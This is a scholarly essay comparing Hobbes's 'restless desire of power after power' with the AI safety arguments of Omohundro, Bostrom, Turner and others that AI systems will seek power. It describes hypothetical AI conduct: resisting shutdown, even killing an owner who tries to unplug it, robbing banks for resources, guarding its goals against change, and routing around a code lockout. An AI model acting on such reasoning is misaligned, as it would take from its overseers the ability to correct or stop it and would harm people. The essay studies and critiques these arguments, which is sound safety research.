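# Hobbes's "Restless Desire of Power after Power" and the Argument That AI Systems Will Seek Power

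## Why Hobbes thought people seek ever more power

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that AI systems may come to seek power, in the form of money, computing hardware, influence over people, or the ability to stop anyone from switching them off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Alexander Turner and colleagues each gave a version of this argument. All the versions rely on the difference between a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which the agent wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. A traveller who wants to see Rome also wants a train ticket, but stops wanting the ticket if she no longer wants to see Rome. Power is useful for so many purposes that agents with very different final goals might all want it, even if they don't enjoy having it. This is an example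 of what Bostrom called instrumental convergence.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) made an argument of similar form about people. In *Leviathan* (1651), he defended strong government. He published the book after a decade in which England fought a civil war, executed its king and abolished the monarchy. Michael Oakeshott (2000), in his *Introduction to Leviathan*, attributes Hobbes's motivation to what Hobbes called "grief for the present calamities of my country".

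### The argument in five steps

Hobbes gives the argument in the first two paragraphs of chapter 11, *Of the Difference of Manners*. By "manners" he means the qualities that bear on people's living together in peace, and he waves away the question of how to pick one's teeth in company. With a definition borrowed from the chapter before, the argument runs:

1. Happiness, or "felicity", is continual success in getting what one desires, one thing after another. Life has no last end at which desire could rest, and a person without desires could no more live than a person without senses.
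2. People therefore want to secure the way to their future desires, as well as to enjoy what they have in front of them now.
3. Power is the means of doing so. In chapter 10, which belongs to Part I, *Of Man*, Hobbes defines a person's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good".
4. Nobody can assure the means he now has (make it more likely that he keeps them) without acquiring more.
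5. Hence all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death".

The words "continual success" come from a definition earlier in the book. The article *Hobbes On Scientific Happiness* treats that definition as Hobbes's most systematic statement on happiness.

Steps 1 to 3 make power an instrumental goal without specifying people's final goals. Hobbes says people pursue different things because they have different passions and different opinions about what causes what. The word "apparent" in his definition allows for these differences, because it makes power whatever helps a person get what seems good to him. Strength, eloquence, riches, reputation, friends and good luck all qualify. Hobbes had already linked wanting to power in *Elements of Law*, a treatise he finished in 1640, where he argues that whoever expects a future pleasure must suppose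 he has some power to attain it.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Hobbes asserts in chapter 11 without defending. Chapter 10 gives it limited support. He compares power there to fame, and to heavy bodies that move faster the further they go, which would explain why the powerful can easily gain more power but not why they need to. One of his examples even counts against step 4. He says riches are power when their owner is generous, because generosity wins him friends and servants, but without it they "expose men to Envy, as a Prey", so a miser who doubles his fortune has more to lose and more people who would like to take it.

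There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5, because a person who needs more power than he has today might eventually have enough. Hobbes can close this gap in two ways, both consistent with the phrase "power after power". He can appeal to step 1, since new desires keep coming and each requires means to satisfy it, or to step 4, since whatever a person gains becomes one more thing he could lose.

### The person who would settle for less

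In the sentence behind step 4, Hobbes writes that the cause of the restless desire is "not always" that someone hopes for a keener delight than he has had so far, or that he "cannot be content with a moderate power". He thinks these are sometimes the cause, and greedy and ambitious people appear throughout the book. But his argument also applies to someone with modest tastes. A farmer might want only this year's harvest and the same again next year. He could lose the harvest, so he also wants a fence, then a store of grain, then neighbours who owe him favours, and each of these is more power by the definition in chapter 10.

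Hobbes rests his explanation on an insecurity argument, in which an agent seeks more power because it could lose the means it has. In a usefulness argument, an agent seeks more power because more means serve its goal better, whether or not the means it has are threatened. Hobbes also mentions the person who hopes for a "more intensive delight", who could be reasoning in this second way.

Hobbes uses kings to show that insecurity doesn't move only the weak. Kings have more power than anyone, yet they still work to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad. But he adds that "when that is done, there succeedeth a new desire", which in some kings is for fame from new conquest, in others for ease and sensual pleasure, and in others for admiration or for flattery of their skill in some art. The phrase "when that is done" suggests that a king can finish securing himself, which is odd from someone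 who thinks the desire for power ends only in death. The king stays restless afterwards because of the endless desire described in step 1. Of the kings on the list, only the would-be conqueror is plainly after more power, and the one who turns to ease seems to have stopped seeking it.

Two chapters later Hobbes is less confident that rulers ever finish securing their power. He writes that sovereigns live "in continual jealousies", like gladiators with their weapons pointing and their eyes on one another. They keep forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers, and spies among their neighbours.

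### Where rivals come in

Hobbes mentions no rival in the key sentence. A person who could lose his crop to drought or his strength to illness would have the same reason to want a reserve. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Hobbes, Locke and Professor Macpherson* (1964) that Robinson Crusoe, even without Man Friday, could suffer from the restless desire of power and set about dominating his island. But Hobbes introduces rivals soon after. His next sentence is about kings, who have subjects to control and foreign enemies to fight. The next paragraph opens by saying that when people compete for riches, honour or command, each gets what he wants by killing, subduing, supplanting or repelling the other.

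In chapter 13, Hobbes gives the support that step 4 lacked. He starts by claiming that people are roughly equal, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. Equal ability gives people equal hope of reaching their ends, so two people become enemies when they want the same thing and cannot both have it. Anyone who plants, builds or holds a good piece of land must expect others to join forces to take it, and perhaps to kill him. A successful invader then faces the same danger from the next one. This danger leads to distrust, which Hobbes calls "diffidence". He thinks the most reasonable response is "anticipation", which means striking first, by force or trickery, and mastering as many people as one can until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger.

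That gives anticipation a stopping point in principle, but equality keeps people from reaching it. If the weakest can always kill the strongest, no amount of power is enough, and in chapter 14 Hobbes concludes that under these conditions no one is secure, "how strong or wise soever he be".

Hobbes also returns to the person of modest tastes in chapter 13. He says some people enjoy conquest and carry it "farther than their security requires". Others would gladly stay "at ease within modest bounds", but they would not survive for long if they only defended themselves. So a few conquerors are enough to make everyone else seek more power. Where nobody can tell who the conquerors are, suspicion presumably has the same effect.

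In the *Elements*, written eleven years before *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined power by comparison with a rival's. He wrote that one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's, so power is "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. If two evenly matched neighbours each double their strength, neither gains power on this definition, but both do on the definition in *Leviathan*, because both have better means than before. There is still a trace of the older idea in chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, where natural power is the "eminence" of someone's faculties, meaning that they stand out.

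Sandra Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, gives reasons not to rely too heavily on Hobbes's wording of 1640. Field shows that in most of the *Elements* Hobbes uses "power" for a person's faculties, and that he describes evenly matched people as equal in power, though on the strict definition they would have none. How someone's faculties compare with other people's affects what they achieve, but it isn't part of what the word means. If two people race for an apple, the slower one's speed gets him nothing, but he still has that speed. Field finds a change in *Leviathan*, where a person's power consists largely in other people's help or forbearance, as when a reputation for power attracts those who need protection. Crusoe can still have power in Hobbes's general sense, but much of the list in chapter 10 consists of friends, servants, reputation and noble birth, which are no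 use to someone alone on an island.

### Answers to insecurity other than acquiring

Later in chapter 11, Hobbes writes that fear of oppression also disposes a person "to anticipate, or to seek aid by society", the only two ways he sees to secure life and liberty. Many people, however, are willing to obey a common power, a ruler who stands over all of them. Love of ease and pleasure inclines them to obey because they would rather not depend on their own efforts for protection. Fear of death and wounds has the same effect, as does the desire for knowledge and the arts of peace, which requires leisure and therefore someone else's protection. The needy and hardy resist, as do those with ambitions of military command. Hobbes compares their efforts to keep wars going to losing card players' hope for a new shuffle.

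Seeking allies is consistent with step 4, because Hobbes counts friends as a form of power in chapter 10 ("strengths united"), so someone who joins a league gains power. Obedience is harder to reconcile with that step. In chapter 14 Hobbes tells people to lay down their right to all things, provided that others do the same, and in chapter 17 they confer their power and strength on one man or one assembly, out of the same insecurity that drove them to acquire power.

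The difference lies in their surroundings. A promise to live peacefully protects nobody until some ruler can enforce it, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and until then each person will rely on his own strength. So step 4 also needs the premise that nobody else will reliably protect what one has. Hobbes thinks some of the worry remains even under a government. He points out that in a country with laws and armed officers, people still carry weapons when they travel, lock their doors at night, and lock their chests against their own children and servants.

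### Insecurity, vanity or the market

Scholars disagree about why, in Hobbes's account, people seek ever more power. The answer affects how far his argument applies beyond the England of his time, or beyond human beings. Vanity is a human passion and only some societies have a market economy, but anyone with plans and something to lose can be insecure.

Leo Strauss, a German-American political philosopher, thought the desire for power was rooted in vanity. In *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1936) he argued that Hobbes built his politics on a moral contrast between vanity, which is unjust, and the fear of violent death, which is just. Strauss thought Hobbes introduced the more neutral "striving for power" later, as he tried to make his psychology fit the new natural science. The *Elements* offers good evidence for the role of vanity. Hobbes compares life there to a race with no other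 goal or prize than "being foremost", in which misery is continually being outrun and felicity is continually outrunning the next person. *Leviathan* offers evidence too. Chapter 13 lists glory as one of the three causes of quarrel, beside competition and diffidence, and chapter 17 says people cannot live together as bees and ants do because man's joy "consisteth in comparing himself with other men".

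However, Hobbes warns that the comparison with a race "holdeth not in every point". Two chapters earlier, he defines felicity as continual delight, which consists in prospering, without reference to competitors.

C. B. Macpherson, a Canadian political theorist, gave an economic explanation instead. In *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962), he argued that Hobbes's lawless men are the men of seventeenth-century England with only the law taken away. The blog post *possessive individualism* (2011) recounts that Macpherson found three models of society in Hobbes: customary or status society, simple market society and possessive market society. He thought Hobbes's struggle for power required the last, in which people own their energy and skill as commodities and owe society nothing for them. Macpherson's best evidence is in chapter 10, where Hobbes says that a man's worth is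 "his Price", the amount others would give for the use of his power, and that the buyer sets it. Macpherson also drew on the sentence about power as excess, which he took to mean that every person's power is opposed to everyone else's.

D. J. C. Carmichael, in *C. B. Macpherson's "Hobbes": A Critique* (1983), found no direct evidence in *Leviathan* for such a universal opposition of powers. He noted that even the sentence in the *Elements* is about one man and "another", not each against all. Berlin accepted that the market had influenced Hobbes's language, but thought that wanting the same roots, or the same cave to sleep in, was enough to set two people against each other. He also asked whether Thrasymachus and Callicles, the defenders of naked power in Plato's dialogues, had lived in a market society.

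Berlin traced Hobbes's fear to the wars of religion. Assassins killed Henry III and Henry IV of France, William the Silent and the Duke of Buckingham, all of them powerful men. These cases fit well with chapter 13's claim that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest. They are harder to reconcile with chapter 11's claim that people need more power to secure what they already have, because it is hard to see how more power would have saved these men.

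Strauss discussed Macpherson's book in a 1964 seminar. The publisher of the seminar transcript, titled *Leo Strauss on Hobbes*, reports that Strauss's and Macpherson's rival explanations of the war of all against all led Strauss to reconsider his earlier writings on Hobbes.

The text of chapter 11 better supports insecurity as the explanation. In a parallel passage from 1640, Hobbes wrote that people's appetite for power keeps growing as long as they "think themselves behind any other" in some kind of power. His examples were two Roman emperors who had everything else: Nero took up music and poetry, and Commodus took up the art of the gladiator. In 1651 Hobbes kept the example of a ruler who wants to be admired for his skill in an art, but he first gave a new reason, that people cannot be sure of keeping what they already have. Strauss took the greater prominence of power over honour in the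 later work as a sign that Hobbes was hiding the moral basis of his thought. Field thinks instead that Hobbes's understanding of what enables people to achieve their ends had changed, which is the simpler explanation. Vanity and competition remain important in Hobbes's account as reasons why other people are dangerous.

People respond to the dangers they believe they face. *Hobbes On Scientific Happiness* describes a powerful man in the state of nature (Hobbes's condition without government) who thinks his strength makes him less vulnerable than others, and so feels no constant threat of death. The article grants that such people are probably few. According to the reasoning of chapter 13, the man is wrong about his safety, but as long as he believes he is safe, fear gives him no motive to acquire more power.

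## Omohundro's and Bostrom's case that almost any goal makes power useful

The strong man who believes he is safe might still want more land, because it would get him more of whatever he enjoys. Most of the modern case that AI will seek power rests on this kind of usefulness argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would try to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals looked harmless, unless their designers took care to prevent it.

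### The chess robot

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a March 2008 talk based on the paper, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. The definition applies whatever the goal is, and whether engineers build the system from neural networks or logical rules. His example is a robot that plays chess. In a later version of the example, in *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the robot the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability.

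If the owner tries to unplug the chess robot, any action that keeps the power on has a higher expected utility than letting him do it, because an unplugged robot wins no more games. The robot would therefore resist even if nobody had programmed it to fear death. If it expects him to keep trying, stopping him permanently has an even higher expected utility, and because the utility function counts only chess, it assigns no penalty to killing him.

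The robot also needs computing hardware to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would have this reason even if nobody threatened the hardware it already had, because more resources would still help. This differs from its reason for resisting shutdown, which is to avoid losing the means it has. Both reasons appear in Omohundro's claim that a system would rather acquire resources early, so that it can use them for longer and keep others from using them.

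Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", by which he means that they will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". For example, a robot might leave its owner alone if its utility function also counted human lives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adopts the idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

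Forbidding a behaviour may not be enough to counteract the drive behind it. Omohundro considers trying to stop a system from rewriting itself by locking it out of its own code or giving it a revulsion at the idea. He expects a capable system to treat both as obstacles, and perhaps to build another agent that runs the improved code on its behalf. He would rather put concern for others into the utility function and back it with laws and enforcement. It isn't obvious why this would work better, since a revulsion is also part of what the system wants, and a badly specified concern for others could leave similar gaps. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) grants that simple proposals tend to produce the same kinds of behaviour in a more complicated form. He also says that the drives apply to companies, committees and bacteria, and that the exceptions are "perverse" goals,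 such as turning oneself off.

Omohundro relies on a theorem, which he traces to John von Neumann, that an agent risks losing resources for nothing unless it acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel even without an adversary, and an adversary who notices can make money from it. Business competitors and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that somebody is exploiting now. But Omohundro says that a system that can examine and rewrite itself will consider "not just threats that currently exist but all possible vulnerabilities", as long as repairing them doesn't take too many resources.

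This comes close to what Hobbes calls diffidence, because the system guards against enemies who may never appear. But it does so by correcting its own reasoning, and most of the other protective measures Omohundro lists are also inward: the system hardens its body, stores its data in several places, and watches for deception. Hobbes's frightened man tries to master other people, whereas the chess robot does so only if its owner keeps trying to unplug it. Bostrom also doubts that agents have a general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by keeping a few incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them.

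### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence, a system whose reasoning far exceeds any human's, might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. We can infer little about its final goals from its intelligence, but we may be able to infer more about the means it will choose. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

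Bostrom discusses five instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged ("goal-content integrity"), cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Power is not on the list, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that the concept plays little explicit role in either Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's, although survival, resources, information and a better mind all increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. All four would also count as power by Hobbes's definition.

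An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do something for that goal later if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own life. Bostrom thinks this reason is weaker for software than for people, because a program that can copy itself may lose little when one copy stops, as long as the others have the same final goal. He treats keeping one's goals as more fundamental than survival. Hobbes's people expect new desires to replace their old ones and want means that will serve the new ones too, whereas Bostrom's agent usually has a reason to stop its final goals from changing.

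Better reasoning and better tools help with most goals, but they take time and effort to acquire, and Bostrom grants that an agent with reliable advisers might not bother to become smarter. He mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less.

### Why an agent without rivals would keep acquiring

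Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence with nobody to impress or outdo would stop gathering resources at some modest level, such as enough computing power to run its mind and a virtual world. One might infer this from the behavior of people, who gather far more than they need to live and, in Bostrom's view, do a great deal of it to gain status, mates, friends and influence.

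His first reply is that resources gain more uses as technology improves. An agent with mature technology can turn matter and energy into almost anything, so it could always use more of them to run its mind faster or for longer, create more minds or whole civilisations, or build backups of itself. These projects could easily consume more than one planet.

Resources also become easier to acquire. Bostrom describes von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and reproduce themselves, with which an agent could gradually colonise a large part of the universe after one successful launch. With so little needed to start, even resources of slight value are worth taking. This changes little if the agent discounts the future heavily. When it considers a launch a hundred million years from now, it gives little weight to both the resources the probe will bring in and those the launch will use, because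 the discount shrinks both by roughly the same factor.

Finally, defences can always improve. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos to calculate better uses for the planet and to protect it. Each new layer of protection adds less safety than the one before, but if each also takes fewer resources, the agent may always have reason to build another. This argument from insecurity is the closest Bostrom comes to Hobbes's claim that nobody can assure the means he has without acquiring more.

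Bostrom's most extreme example, in a footnote, is an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. If it begins with a one per cent doubt and each test cuts that doubt to a tenth, the gains in confidence shrink from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09 and then 0.009, but they never reach zero. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

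Bostrom adds the demanding condition that acquiring more has no relevant downside for the agent. If the agent disliked running each test as much as it disliked a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it would stop after four tests.

Bostrom draws his conclusion about unlimited acquisition only for a singleton, an agent that has no significant rival or opposition and can therefore decide policy for the whole world. Other agents may not find expansion worthwhile if they lack technology that lets them expand using few resources, or if they compete with agents of similar power that have, for instance, already taken the resources within reach. He adds that strategy among powerful agents complicates the thesis "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had already argued that an AI system unsure of defeating humanity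 has less motive to fight rather than cooperate.

Bostrom notes that a singleton that isn't certain it will stay united might even avoid technologies that would help rebels or make a collapse worse. A world government might decline to develop weapons of mass destruction for that reason.

### How the arguments compare with Hobbes's

Hobbes's conflict arises in nearly the opposite setting, among near equals.

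| | Hobbes | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the desire | New desires keep coming, and present means could be lost | Shutdown would defeat almost any goal, and more resources would serve it | The same means raise the chances of achieving many final goals |
| Role of rivals | Near equals who may attack first | People who may pull the plug, and adversaries who exploit mistakes | None needed; rivals of similar power complicate the thesis |
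| Role of uncertainty | Nobody can tell who will attack | Weaknesses that nobody exploits yet may matter later | The goal may not really be achieved, and defences may fail |
| Stopping point | Death; obedience to a common ruler offers another route to safety | Where something counteracts the drive, or it costs too much | Where more resources aren't worth their cost, which for a singleton may be the edge of the reachable universe |

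If an agent has no rivals, Bostrom's argument gets simpler, but Hobbes's claim about assurance loses the support that chapter 13 gives it. Tarsney reaches a related conclusion through decision theory. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility. But he thinks the usefulness of power may tell us relatively little about what agents will do in a world of many powers, where even the strongest cannot hope for that much power and could lose a quiet private life by seeking it.

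The resemblance is no evidence that Hobbes influenced either author. Bostrom discusses David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, and takes an example from Derek Parfit, but does not mention Hobbes in his text or references. Omohundro's talk and his posts of 2013 and 2016 draw on economics and evolution, and do not mention Hobbes either. Hobbes is a precursor only in that he gave an argument of similar form earlier. Other writers made the connection afterwards. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation among AI systems that learn from rewards, quotes Hobbes's line about "power after power". It treats his materialism, the view that all desire and action have mechanical causes, as the part of his thought that most obviously applies to AI, which is a different point from the one about insecurity.

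### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Power might increase the chances of achieving many different goals, a claim Thorstad calls Goal Realization. It doesn't follow that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power, which he calls Goal Pursuit. And an agent could pursue some power without pursuing so much that humanity permanently lost control of its future. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue that much power, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

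Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot would rob banks because its only goal is chess. So the disagreement is partly about whether real AI systems will be that single-minded.

Thorstad accepts that training can produce goals the designers didn't intend. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But a system's goals could be slightly wrong without being catastrophic, such as placing a little too much value on people drinking green tea. He also thinks language models understand instructions too well to make the wilder mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research if it were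 a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence of how a system would act, because it can state a moral reason without acting on it.

Tarsney, responding to earlier work by Thorstad, offers a reply to the point about scruples. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Such preferences might then cancel out on average, and the usefulness of power could still make agents more likely to seek it. This reply depends on the assumption of ignorance, but developers try to train particular preferences into their systems. Tarsney also acknowledges that he has given no argument that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything close to random.

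### Desires chosen at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that desires are random and still finds less convergence than Bostrom claimed. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could be. The numbers are random. Every world has the same expected value, values above and below that average are equally likely, and the values of different worlds are independent. In a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options.

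When there are more than two options, some are still more likely than others to be the best. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an option with many possible outcomes is an average of many random numbers, so it tends to fall in the middle. An option with one certain outcome is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In one example with three options, their chances of being the best are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

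Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose new desires would make her choose prize A, while her present ones leave her free to choose between A and B. Keeping her present desires gives her the better of two random values, while changing them gives her only one. If all three values come from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two-thirds of the time. For a similar reason, she tends to favour options that lead to more choices later.

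Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so she is more likely to play than to take the safe option. He also points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail.

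Commenters on a draft of Gallow's paper replied that none of his models includes an action that makes later ones more effective, such as improving technology or gathering resources. One commenter compared making a million small changes to the world with improving technology once and then making 999,999 larger changes. An agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of these two plans, as Gallow proved. But for most random desires, the best of all the available plans could begin with improving technology, because larger changes make more outcomes achievable.

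Gallow had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that more plans involve gaining power, but that those plans are also less predictable. The biases he had identified therefore work in opposite directions, and he didn't know which was stronger. The commenter then proposed a world with no chance events, where better technology leaves the number of available actions unchanged, so neither bias applies. This reply doesn't refute Gallow's proofs, but the proofs don't show that resources and technology aren't convergent goals in such a world.

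Another commenter objected to choosing desires at random, arguing that the only non-arbitrary way to say which goals are likely is to look at the training that produces AI systems. That objection applies to Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" as much as to Gallow's random ones.

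## What Turner and colleagues proved about power and open options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied which actions would be best for the largest number of possible goals, rather than picking an agent's desires at random. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, they proved that for a simple kind of agent in many environments, most goals make it best to keep its options open, and therefore to avoid shutdown.

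### The model and its measure of power

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system (the agent) learns from rewards. At each step the agent is in one of a finite number of states, such as positions on a board. Its action, sometimes combined with chance, determines whether it moves to another state or stays where it is. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that reward for every step it spends there.

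The discount rate, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Each step the agent has to wait multiplies a reward's value by γ. At a rate of 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value, and at 0.99 for about nine-tenths, so a higher rate means a more patient agent. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

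They understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it with a quantity they call POWER:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here V* is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R could collect from state s onwards, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts this total into an average per step, because the discounts on all future steps add up to γ/(1−γ). If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

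Like Hobbes's definition of power, the formula doesn't depend on any particular goal. But Hobbes's people expect their desires to change, whereas Turner's agent keeps one reward function. The formula averages over goals the agent might have had.

### Shutdown or three doors

An example simpler than those in the paper shows how the measure works. An agent must either shut down for good or enter a room with three doors, which lead to states A, B and C. If it enters, it must pick one state and stay there permanently. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The discount rate is close to one, so the agent cares about where it ends up and hardly at all about the one step it spends in the room.

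The rewards of the four permanent states can be ranked in 24 orders. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the best state is behind one of the doors, so the agent should enter the room. The shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random number, because an agent there has no choices left. In the room the agent can take the highest of three random numbers, which averages 3/4.

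The agent enters the room because three states are more likely than a single state to include the best one. Nobody threatens it, and it has nothing to lose. The example and the theorems it illustrates therefore support the usefulness argument.

### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on drawing rewards from one particular distribution. They take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They call an action better for most reward functions if, for every reward function they start with, at least as many rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative. "Most" can therefore mean a tie, but they prove a stronger result for cases where one action leads to worthwhile options that the other lacks.

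Suppose shutdown has a reward of 0.9, and A, B and C have 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. This agent prefers shutdown. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and A, it prefers the room. The same swap turns each arrangement that favours shutdown into a different one that favours the room, so the arrangements favouring shutdown can never outnumber those favouring the room. Turner and colleagues' proofs rely on such swaps. In this example we could also swap shutdown with B or C, so 18 arrangements favour the room and 6 favour shutdown.

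One of their two main results holds at any discount rate. In the paper's example, an agent can go left or right, and either way it reaches a pair of connected places. It can stay in either place on the right, but in only one on the left. Anything it could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, so most reward functions favour going right, and going right also tends to lead to more POWER. The result requires the options to match exactly at every step, and few environments meet that condition.

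The other result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Only the long run matters to them, so the match need not include the steps along the way. Such agents tend to end up wherever there are more long-run possibilities. A shutdown state offers only one, so they tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but dropping the usual score. In their example, turning left gets the player killed by a ghost and ends the game on a single final screen, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the real score.

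This second result applies to the room with three doors because entering the room takes an extra step that shutdown doesn't. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing in the room, and would be equally likely to prefer either.

Turner and colleagues show that their theorems are not true simply because power is defined as whatever helps. They give a case in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the action that leads to less POWER is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. The state with more POWER gives access to every place the other state does, plus one more. Unless that extra place is the best one, the agent gets to the best place sooner through the state with less POWER.

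POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Anyone could pick the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say everyone has the power to win. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues suggest counting only the policies the agent knows about. In their example, a world has five permanent states, and the agent knows how to reach three of them. If rewards are uniformly distributed, its POWER in this revised sense is 3/4, and it rises to 5/6 once the agent learns how to reach the other two. An agent can therefore gain power by learning, even if its environment stays the same.

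### Adding a threat

Now suppose the agent in the room might lose its choice. With probability q it can still pick any of the three doors. With probability 1−q two of the doors lock, and it ends up in state A regardless of its goal. State A alone is worth 1/2 on average, so the agent's expected POWER on entering is 0.75q + 0.5(1−q). If q is 0.6, this comes to 0.65. A guard that raises q to 0.9 would raise POWER to 0.725 without adding any doors, and the agent would gain what Hobbes calls assurance.

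The table compares the guard with a fourth door, leading to one more permanent state.

| | No guard (q = 0.6) | Guard (q = 0.9) | No threat (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three doors | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| Four doors | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The fourth door adds 0.05 to the POWER of a safe agent, but only 0.03 to that of an unguarded one, which may never get to use the door. This kind of insecurity therefore makes further options less valuable and protection more valuable. Protection also gains value as the agent acquires more options, much as it did for Hobbes's miser when he doubled his fortune. The guard adds 0.075 with three doors and 0.09 with four.

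These are averages over many goals. In a third of cases A is the best of the three states, so the guard is worth nothing to the agent. Also, the threat in this example is random, whereas a rival might respond to the guard by hiring one of his own. Working out what the agent should do then would require a model of a contest.

### From open doors to other people's resources

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents with optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Their model contains no other agent with goals of its own, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when or why agents that seek POWER would disempower others. They also expect agents that maximise average reward to stop people from deactivating them if they can. This is also an extrapolation, since a theorem about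 which states an agent prefers does not by itself describe what happens when people try to turn the agent off.

The gap matters for what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent could seek POWER to save the whales. It might even keep more options open by leaving people in charge of their own affairs, because it would have fewer agents to interact with in a world without people.

Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, extended POWER to games with several players. A player's POWER is the best reward it could expect if the others kept to their strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. Stavrianos studied constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. He proved that the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only when every player is already responding as well as possible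 to the others, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Two chess beginners both have the power to win, because either could beat the other by playing perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, each has a POWER of 1, even though their rewards must add up to 0. As they improve, they leave each other fewer mistakes to exploit, and their combined POWER falls towards 0. Among skilled players in such a game, POWER is scarce, and a player can gain it only if another loses it.

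Under these conditions POWER behaves much like power in Hobbes's *Elements*, where a person's power is only the amount by which it exceeds another's, and equal powers cancel out. Two people who play rock, paper, scissors at random each have a POWER of 0, because neither could do better by switching. If both always play rock, each has a POWER of 1, because either could win by switching to paper.

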